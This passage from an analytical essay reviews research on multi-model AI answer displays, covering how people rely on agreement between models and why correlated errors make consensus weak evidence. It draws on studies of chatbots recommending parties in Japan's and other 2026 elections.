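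The interviews are more informative. Several participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said that if the main answer never changed, they would not even check Google. This is risky, as one of the experiment's own questions shows. It was a puzzle that asked which of three women has an elder brother. In a published set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, who cannot have one because the puzzle states that she is the oldest child in her family.

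Disagreement did not always reduce trust. One participant thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew. Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted several answers more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

### Contradictions and sources within one answer

A single answer can also contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions and showed them answers from an invented AI called Theta. One wrong answer put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

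Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions reduced overreliance, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers that were disproved by the figures beside them.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations rather than inserting them, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected correct answers just as readily, which is the problem that appeared in Tokyo.

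Kim and colleagues did find one feature, links to sources, that led people to rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation without links raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Links let people check a claim, whereas a second AI answer only shows whether another system gave a similar one. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The links also led mostly to accurate pages, which is not guaranteed for a political question.

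### Second opinions on request

Disagreement might be more useful if people saw it only when they wanted it. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three experiments in which participants used an AI model's advice to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgment of every review. They followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct AI advice more often, especially when the second opinion frequently disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer.

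The second experiment, with 516 participants, varied the stated source of the second opinion. The second opinion had similar effects whether participants thought it came from a person or from another AI model, which makes the results relevant to multi-model displays. The similarity also suggests that people respond mainly to whether a second opinion agrees, and much less to its source.

Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right. The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could request a second opinion. Among everyone with this option, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, much as before. Among those who requested at least one second opinion, overreliance fell without a detectable rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

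This is the most encouraging result for a button that lets users ask another model. It is also less certain than the others, because participants chose whether to ask for a second opinion. Lu and colleagues compared those who asked with similar people who had no access to second opinions, but those who asked may still have been more careful or better at judging when the AI was wrong. A button would also do little to help a voter who sees no reason to doubt a fluent but mistaken answer.

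### Groups of agents and contested opinions

All the experiments so far used questions with right answers, apart from the advice question in the study by Swoopes and colleagues. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues studied opinions instead. They had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The discussion content was the same regardless of the number of agents, but people with several agents read it as the views of a group.

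Participants moved further towards the agents' view when several agents opposed them than when one did. When several agents agreed with them, their existing views became more extreme. These shifts were no larger with five agents than with three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved further away from the agents' view. Younger participants were more susceptible to the agents' influence.

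Song and colleagues gave all the agents in a discussion the same stance. Ghosh and colleagues, who propose showing users several personas of one model, mistakenly describe these agents as having distinct stances and cite the experiment as evidence that several voices can widen the range of views people encounter. The results are better evidence of a danger in persona displays: several voices from one model can push people harder in one direction than a single voice making the same points.

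People's reasons for conforming may depend on the kind of question. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment reported more pressure to align with the majority when they faced several agents. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, that experiment also suggested that people did not see the agents' agreement as a sign of reliability, whereas people in Tokyo did when the question had a correct answer. With a ballot measure, people might treat agreement between models on its cost as evidence, but experience agreement on whether to support it more as group pressure.

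### How far the results apply to politics

The Tokyo figures may not apply to voters. The trees were equally accurate, and the experimenters chose them to differ. Leading chatbots may learn from similar material and repeat the same errors, so their unanimous answers could be wrong more often than the trees' were, while people might find them just as persuasive. The predictions also had only two possible answers. Models asked about a housing measure could differ over the figures, the assumptions or the meaning of the question, and a voter might not be able to identify a majority.

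The experiment may also overstate how much attention people pay to a panel, because participants had to read each adviser's explanation and pass a check, whereas someone using a chatbot can stop after the first column. None of these experiments gave people a synthesiser's summary of where different models agreed and differed, which Model Council and Microsoft's Council offer. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest structuring the advisers' reasons so that they are easier to compare, but warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase overreliance.

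The largest gap is party loyalty. Participants in Tokyo had no reason to want a stranger's income to be above or below $50,000, but a voter may want a particular answer about immigration or taxes to be true, and may give more weight to the model that supplies it. A divided panel made people more cautious in Tokyo, but it could make voters less cautious, because each side could find an adviser that agreed with it.

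*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a trial closer to politics. Its 412 participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines, a mix of true and false ones that favoured different sides. They then checked four with a chatbot that leaned towards one side and four with a chatbot that leaned towards the other. This design can show whether people respond differently to a chatbot that shares their politics. But participants never saw both chatbots' answers about the same headline, so they did not have to choose between conflicting answers.

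There is good evidence that partisans would judge such a pair of answers unevenly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people each rated four AI answers on political issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 for answers written from the participant's side and below 0.5 for answers from the opposing side. These ratings don't measure reliance, because people can dislike an answer but still accept a fact in it. To measure reliance, an experimenter could show partisans conflicting answers to a factual question, vary which party the correct answer suits, and report the switching and keeping rates separately for welcome and unwelcome answers.

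## How much agreement between models is worth as evidence

Tsuchiya and Baba picked advisers that made different mistakes, but chatbots may make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar the mistakes of three companies' models are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The questions closed between January 2019 and December 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. The models read each question with some background and replied with only a probability.

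Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that gives an event an 80% chance has an error of 0.8 if the event doesn't happen and −0.2 if it does. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with each of theirs at about 0.74 or 0.75, for an average of 0.77. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors were no help in predicting another's, and 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

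The models answered in 2025, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. To check, Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. On the other 414, the average correlation was 0.78, so these suspected leaks don't explain the result. The filter is rough because it misses outcomes that only one or two models had learned and removes events that were easy to foresee.

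Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with a range of about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That range comes from research published in 2014, not from the Metaculus questions, and the real gap is probably smaller. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because the outcome alone would determine both errors. The models did little better than that on the 414 questions, with average squared errors between 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.10 for the combined human forecast. Human forecasters' errors, measured the same way on the same questions, might well correlate above 0.3 too.

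### Whether the models' bias reaches people

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' bias after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. Forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, as would be expected from people following the news. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining association with the models' answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

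This is weak evidence that people are safe from the bias. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. Metaculus also attracts practised forecasters who were more accurate than the models, so they had more reason to resist the bias than a voter asking about an unfamiliar proposition.

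A comparison by topic suggests that people's forecasting biases may have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of a yes most on the topics where the models later did too, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology, both overestimated it by 25 points. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but with only five topics that change could easily be chance, and even the 0.87 correlation just misses statistical significance. If Spiro's reading is right, a user who consults three models may find that all three confirm a bias the user already had.

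### The effective number of advisers

A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into a number of independent advisers. Suppose *n* advisers have equally variable errors, and every pair of them correlates at *r*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one adviser's error. For *m* independent advisers, it is 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives:

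effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three models at *r* = 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones. Three people at *r* = 0.2 are worth 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Spiro puts the models at about 1.3, but that is the limit the effective number approaches, 1/*r*, as *n* grows. Even a hundred models correlated at 0.77 would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces the scatter of errors. It doesn't cover a lean that all the models share, which averaging doesn't reduce. It also doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They altered a dataset's answer key so that one group of models failed together on some questions. The effective number of a ten-model panel rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority answers became less reliable.

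### What a unanimous answer is worth

A voter who sees three models give the same answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. If three independent advisers each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

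Now suppose that the advisers share a single judgment on 77% of questions, which is right 70% of the time, and judge the rest independently. All three are right on 61.8% of questions (0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.343) and wrong on 23.7% (0.77 × 0.3 + 0.23 × 0.027). When they all agree, they are right only about 72% of the time. This is an illustration, not Spiro's estimate. Spiro's models gave probabilities, and real models don't switch between copying one another and answering independently.

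| | Independent advisers | Sharing a judgment on 77% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 37% of questions | 86% of questions |
| Unanimous answer is right | 93% | 72% |
| Two-to-one majority is right | 70% | 70% |
| Any given adviser is right when the panel splits | 57% | 57% |

Someone who had read only one of these advisers would start with 70% confidence. If the advisers are independent, learning that the other two agree raises this by 23 points, and learning that the panel is split lowers it by 13. If they share most of their judgments, agreement raises it by only 2 points, while a split still lowers it by 13. In that case, disagreement is more informative than agreement, though it occurs on only about one question in seven. A disagreement flag can therefore be useful even when agreement between the models is very weak evidence.

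### Which models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models than Spiro did. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike merely because both are often right.

The first dataset came from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models, and contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The second dataset came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions,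 most of them with ten options. There the average pair matched on 42% of shared errors, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages can't be compared with Spiro's 0.77, because they leave out how often two models get the same question wrong.

In the Hugging Face data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression published by Kim, Garg and colleagues implies that two models of average accuracy from different developers would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate would do so on about 74%. A product that combines the best model from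 each of three companies is therefore using models that are especially likely to agree when they are wrong.

Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Good models make few errors, and those may be concentrated on questions with one very plausible wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. But some causes probably lie in the models. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures, but doesn't test which matters most. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of feedback training on three small models, and it slightly reduced their error correlation. The training was brief, so the much longer training that companies use could still increase the correlation. Models can also agree on questions where no answer counts as wrong, as when five of them recommended the same party in Japan's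 2026 election.

### Tests with newer models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors of any two models, despite coming from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

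Kohli also estimated that, on this and two similar datasets, ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent models. Unlike Spiro's comparison, this one uses the same questions for people and models. But it favors people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

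The most recent models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Hossain and colleagues had them pick the better of two AI replies in 400 cases with a known answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated much less.

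Estimates of quantities, such as a measure's cost to a household, may be no better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates.

| | Task | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro: 3 models | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli: 9 models | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
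| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models | Choosing the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small models | Choosing the better reply | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*: 30 estimates | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The correlation depends on the task and the panel, so 0.77 does not apply to language models in general. It is also the highest figure in the table, probably in part because of how Spiro's measure treats unpredictable events. Even at the lower correlations, every panel in the table is worth fewer than three independent advisers.

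Law is closer to what voters ask about. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge that voting fails to recover, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right about as often.

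### Errors that correlated models still catch

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for consulting several models even though their errors are correlated. Four models from different developers had error correlations averaging 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. All four agreed on 85% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Their agreement can be this reliable despite the correlation because a wrong calculation can produce many different results, so two models that both fail will seldom give the same answer.

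Agreement was less reliable on other subjects. Unanimous answers were right 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of all GPQA questions and 46% of all MMLU-Pro questions. The share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer, which Liu calls the "shared-error floor", was 0.4% on the mathematics problems, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use, and comparing the models' answers cannot reveal errors of this kind.

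Agreement between models gives a voter stronger evidence when the answer is specific. If three models independently calculate that a measure would cost a homeowner $63 a year, they are unlikely to have matched by coincidence. They could easily match by coincidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the measure would raise rents. But their agreement on $63 is much weaker evidence if all three took the figure from the same campaign leaflet.

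Disagreement can also expose mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how improbable the wording of one model's answer is under a second model, which reads the answer but doesn't write its own. A display could use this measure to decide when to warn the user, though it would miss any error that both models rate as likely.

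Agreement between models calls for more caution when the question is interpretive. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read tutoring conversations and labelled what each student had misunderstood. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the labels human experts settled on, and more than two human raters agreed before discussing their differences. Summarising a politician's record involves similar judgments about what a statement means, and a group of models might all misread a statement in the same way.

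### What a display could do about it

The most direct remedy is to give less weight to models that tend to err together. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a program to combine 15 models' forecasts of events. The program learned to give more weight to models whose errors were more independent, and a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy. On 94 questions that closed after all the models' training had ended, the weighted forecasts had an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. That is a clear improvement, but only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

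Such weights would be hard to explain to a voter. Nine of the 15 were negative, so the combined forecast fell when one of those models gave an event a higher probability. Reweighting also did little in other tests. Kohli's most reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues tried discounting correlated votes in 11 tests of factual claims and computer code, and found no case that met their conditions for preferring it to a plain majority.

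Choosing a more varied panel of models addresses the problem earlier. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on 113 Metaculus questions, including whether a politician would announce a run for the Senate. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy among the five models tested, but dropping it from the best combination reduced accuracy far more than dropping GPT-5 or Gemini, because its forecasts differed from theirs.

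Adding weak models for variety can leave the majority less accurate than a few strong models alone. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. Weaker models would also trigger more disagreement flags when the stronger ones were right, and in Tokyo a single dissenter was enough to turn people away from a correct majority.

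A product could instead tell users how often its models are right when they agree. Its makers would need to measure this on questions with known answers, such as past election rules or the contents of enacted laws. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to adjust their own methods. The label might read, "All three models agree. On similar questions, unanimous answers were right 85% of the time." (The figure is invented.) This would be easier to understand than an effective number of 1.4, and it would already include the effect of shared errors. The figure would have to be specific to the subject, because Liu's results for mathematics and general knowledge differ so much.

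Showing shared sources requires no such record. If all three answers about the housing measure cite the same county estimate, the display could show "All three figures come from one document" above the columns. The reader would then know there is only one estimate to check. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research, recommends that tests of several models report how much the models' evidence overlaps. It also describes giving each model different evidence, which makes the models less likely to converge on the same answer. That might suit a forecast, but for a question about what a law says, it is better to have every model read the law.

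The overlap in sources should be visible without a click, since most participants in the earlier experiment on links never opened one. A label showing this overlap would cover only the sources that the models retrieve and cite, so it could not show that the models had learned the same mistake in training.

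## Japan's 2026 election: five models, one party

Japan's prime minister called a snap election for 8 February 2026. The 13-day campaign gave voters little time to compare eleven parties, and some asked chatbots for help. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* reports that the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper counted 4,700 election-related posts in January addressed to Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X.

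For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models in the final week of the campaign which party invented voters should support on the party-list ballot. They instructed the models to search the web, name one of the eleven parties and briefly explain the choice. Each prompt included the voter's gender, region (one of eleven) and urban or rural home. Most prompts also included one political opinion as the voter's top priority, drawn from left-leaning and right-leaning positions on 12 issues. The combinations made 1,100 profiles, which Miyazaki and Hall submitted to most of the models every day for a week, for a total of 36,300 queries.

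The five systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. One version of Grok searched only the web, and the other also searched X. Both versions run on the same underlying model, so the five systems use four models.

### What left-leaning voters were told

When the prompt contained no opinion, the models did not share a lean to the left. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41% to 50% of their answers. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini declined to name a party in more than half of their answers. The Japanese Communist Party (JCP) received 0% to 7% of recommendations.

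A left-leaning opinion changed this sharply. For a voter who opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the chance of a JCP recommendation rose by 37 percentage points in Gemini and by 98 in the version of Grok that searched X. Adding the published changes to each model's no-opinion rate gives the approximate share of answers that recommended the JCP:

| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
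|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ban corporate donations | 34% | 92% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Keep the constitution | 55% | 73% | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Phase out nuclear power | 75% | 35% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
| Cooperate with China | 1% | 68% | 43% | 1% | 1% |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | 6% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The models converged strongly on most issues, but not all. All five rarely recommended the JCP to voters who wanted a lower consumption tax or more foreign workers, and their recommendations differed on China.

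The voters' opinions don't explain why the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP). Miyazaki and Hall compared the prompts with the parties' answers to a newspaper questionnaire and with summaries of their manifestos. Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party opposed constitutional amendment, as the JCP did. Seven parties, including the far-right Sanseito, wanted to ban corporate donations, yet Grok recommended the JCP to almost every supporter of a ban. Opposing an anti-espionage law raised JCP recommendations by 57 to 92 points, although according to the manifesto summaries, the Social Democrats opposed such a law and the JCP had no statement on intelligence.

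Right-leaning opinions could produce similar agreement. Supporting constitutional amendment raised recommendations of the LDP by 50 to 68 points, although four other parties also fully supported amendment.

### The explanation from sources

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. The JCP publishes a newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on a website open to everyone, including the programs that collect pages for AI systems. Japan's major newspapers have tried to keep these programs out with robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages they may read. The JCP's site was the second most cited in answers from GPT-5 Mini and from Grok without X. Miyazaki and Hall also asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into journalism and public relations. The models recognised newspapers and broadcasters reliably but labelled some party pages as journalism. *Akahata* is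 hard to classify because the party presents it as a newspaper and it looks like one.

The imbalance in access extends beyond Japan. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Party websites are not misinformation sites, but parties also want their pages to be read. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, expects parties to start writing pages specifically for AI models. If several models read the same page, one party's marketing could appear in every column of a multi-model display.

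The experiment gives reason to doubt that web access explains most of the result. Both versions of Grok used national newspapers, mainly the business daily Nikkei, more than any other type of source, so the barriers had not kept Grok away from them. Yet Grok recommended the JCP to left-leaning voters more often than any other model did.

The runs without web search are stronger evidence. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with search switched off, so the models could not open *Akahata* or any other page. Left-leaning opinions still led to the JCP. The effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. A further test used the companies' most powerful models at the time:

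| Rise in JCP recommendations after a left-leaning opinion | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 requests without search, so it has no comparable figure.)

The pattern therefore does not depend on live access to the JCP's site, though such access may strengthen it in some models. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* goes too far in stating that the sources models can access drive the results. The party's open pages may have influenced the models earlier, through their training text. The models could equally have learned from newspapers and encyclopedias that the JCP is the party best known for defending the constitution. Miyazaki and Hall did not test either possibility. A useful next experiment would leave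 web search on and block only the JCP's site.

### What a multi-model display would have shown

Suppose a voter had put the question to a display combining GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok without X. If each model's answers vary independently around the rates in the first table, the voter would have seen the following:

| Voter's opinion | All three name the JCP | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
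| Ban corporate donations | 82% | 99% |
| Keep the constitution | 28% | 83% |
| Phase out nuclear power | 11% | 53% |
| Cooperate with China | Less than 1% | 30% |

The supporter of a donations ban would usually have seen three companies' models name the same party, with no disagreement flag. A synthesiser model might have written, "All three models recommend the Japanese Communist Party because it wants to ban corporate donations." The statement about the party would be true, but the reader would not learn that six other parties wanted the same ban unless one of the models mentioned it.

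This is an unusual false consensus. The JCP is a correct answer for this voter, but the agreement misleadingly suggests that it fits the voter better than the alternatives. If each model had picked at random among the seven parties that supported a ban, all three would have named the JCP about once in 340 attempts.

On the constitution, the display would more often have shown two models for the JCP and a third that was against it or declined to answer. A flag would have indicated that the models conflicted, but not that three parties matched the voter's opinion equally well.

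Refusals can also leave one model's choice as the only party on the screen. For voters who gave no opinion, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini would both have declined about 36% of the time, while Grok never declined. Companies that train their models to avoid recommending parties may therefore give more influence to a company that doesn't.

Labelling shared sources would have worked poorly here because Gemini included links in only 0.1% of its answers, leaving almost no Gemini sources to compare. Listing the parties that share the voter's position would help more. Hall proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish party positions in a form that AI models can read. With that data, the display could have begun, "Three of the eleven parties oppose amending the constitution: the JCP, Reiwa and the Social Democrats." Every model would then depend on the same source, but voters and parties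 could check it.

### Whether models lean the same way elsewhere

Sweden's September 2026 election offers a broader comparison. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy propositions from Swedish voting guides and added ten of their own. They used 77 templates to ask six models for essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about each proposition. Each request had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which side each text took. The planned check by human coders was not complete.

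For the neutral requests, Bruinsma and colleagues gave each model a position on each proposition, from −2 (against) to +2 (for), and correlated the models' positions across all 107 propositions. The average correlation with the other five models was between 0.77 and 0.82 for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT, and 0.63 for Grok. The formula for the effective number of advisers requires correlations between errors, so these correlations between positions cannot be used in it. They may also partly reflect propositions on which most people agree, since the list included investing in a gender-equal society and leaving the EU.

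Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. GPT differed in how often it avoided taking a side. Most of its texts were neutral or balanced on 77 of the 107 propositions, compared with nine for Grok. A display that put GPT beside Grok would therefore often show a balanced text next to a one-sided one, which a reader could mistake for a dispute between left and right.

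The models looked more alike when Bruinsma and colleagues compared them with political parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six. But Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, and GPT was as close to the Centre Party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A display that named only each model's closest party would have shown all six agreeing, based on differences that could be due to chance. It would also have hidden where the models disagreed with that party, such as on a third legal gender, which the Social Democrats strongly opposed and most of the models tended to support.

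Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, also found that Grok differed from the other models. They tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, in which pressure to take a side grew over four stages. Three judge models scored the values in each response on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero.

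When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, the judges scored it at about +16, so the scale exaggerates the lean. Relative to that score, the seven models lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points. The role-play drew out firmer positions than direct questions did, raising commitment to a stance from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale.

### Why questionnaires and practical answers differ

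Most research on political bias in AI uses questionnaires, whose results can be a poor guide to what a voter will be told. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-guide questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models gave similar, centre-left answers. The leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did. Models from China were no exception. Barmettler calls the choice between so many similar products a "diversity illusion".

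Barmettler then gave nine leading models a short official summary of each of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, leaving eight. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums.

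One explanation is that a model can accept a principle without accepting a particular law and its trade-offs. It might agree that the state should do more for the climate but reject a bill that would fund this with a new tax. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject change will side with them less often, whatever its principles. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. PoliticsBench is some evidence against this as a general rule, because its scenarios also forced trade-offs and most models still scored to the left, though its judges scored values rather than votes on a bill.

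Memorization may also partly explain the shift to the centre. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss public's vote on 97.9% of the referendums, and its training text probably included many of the results. Barmettler argues that memorization could not explain the shift, but it might if centrist parties were on the winning side more often than left-wing ones. For models with known release dates, agreement with the public was not significantly lower on referendums held after their release, but those comparisons involved few votes.

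The referendums also show that similar models can still produce frequent disagreement flags. In German, GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 of the 48 proposals and Grok on 3, so they must have disagreed on at least 20. Many of those flags would have reflected Grok's tendency to vote no, which a Swiss voter could easily have mistaken for an argument against the particular proposal.

Recommending a party also requires information about where the parties stand. In Denmark, researchers found that every model they tested scored at or to the left of the centre on a questionnaire. Yet when they asked chatbots to advise invented voters, the chatbots named the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

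A German test found a tilt in the opposite direction from Japan's. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 real voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its advice with the results of a formula that matched voters to parties using expert ratings. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or BSW. Its advice still matched the formula for just under 70% of voters. For a slim majority of voters, it chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for.

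A maker therefore cannot balance a panel by adding one model with a reputation for leaning right. Grok would have added variety on migration in Sweden, but in Japan it recommended the JCP to left-leaning voters more consistently than the other models did.

### Random variation and real differences

A model can give answers that conflict with each other, as well as with those of another model. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) measured this before Hungary's April election. The civil liberties group wrote profiles that copied party positions exactly and gave each one to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ten times. Given the profile of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT named Fidesz as the closest match in five of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. In separate runs of another prompt, ChatGPT put a voter's match with one party at 25–35% and at 60–70%.

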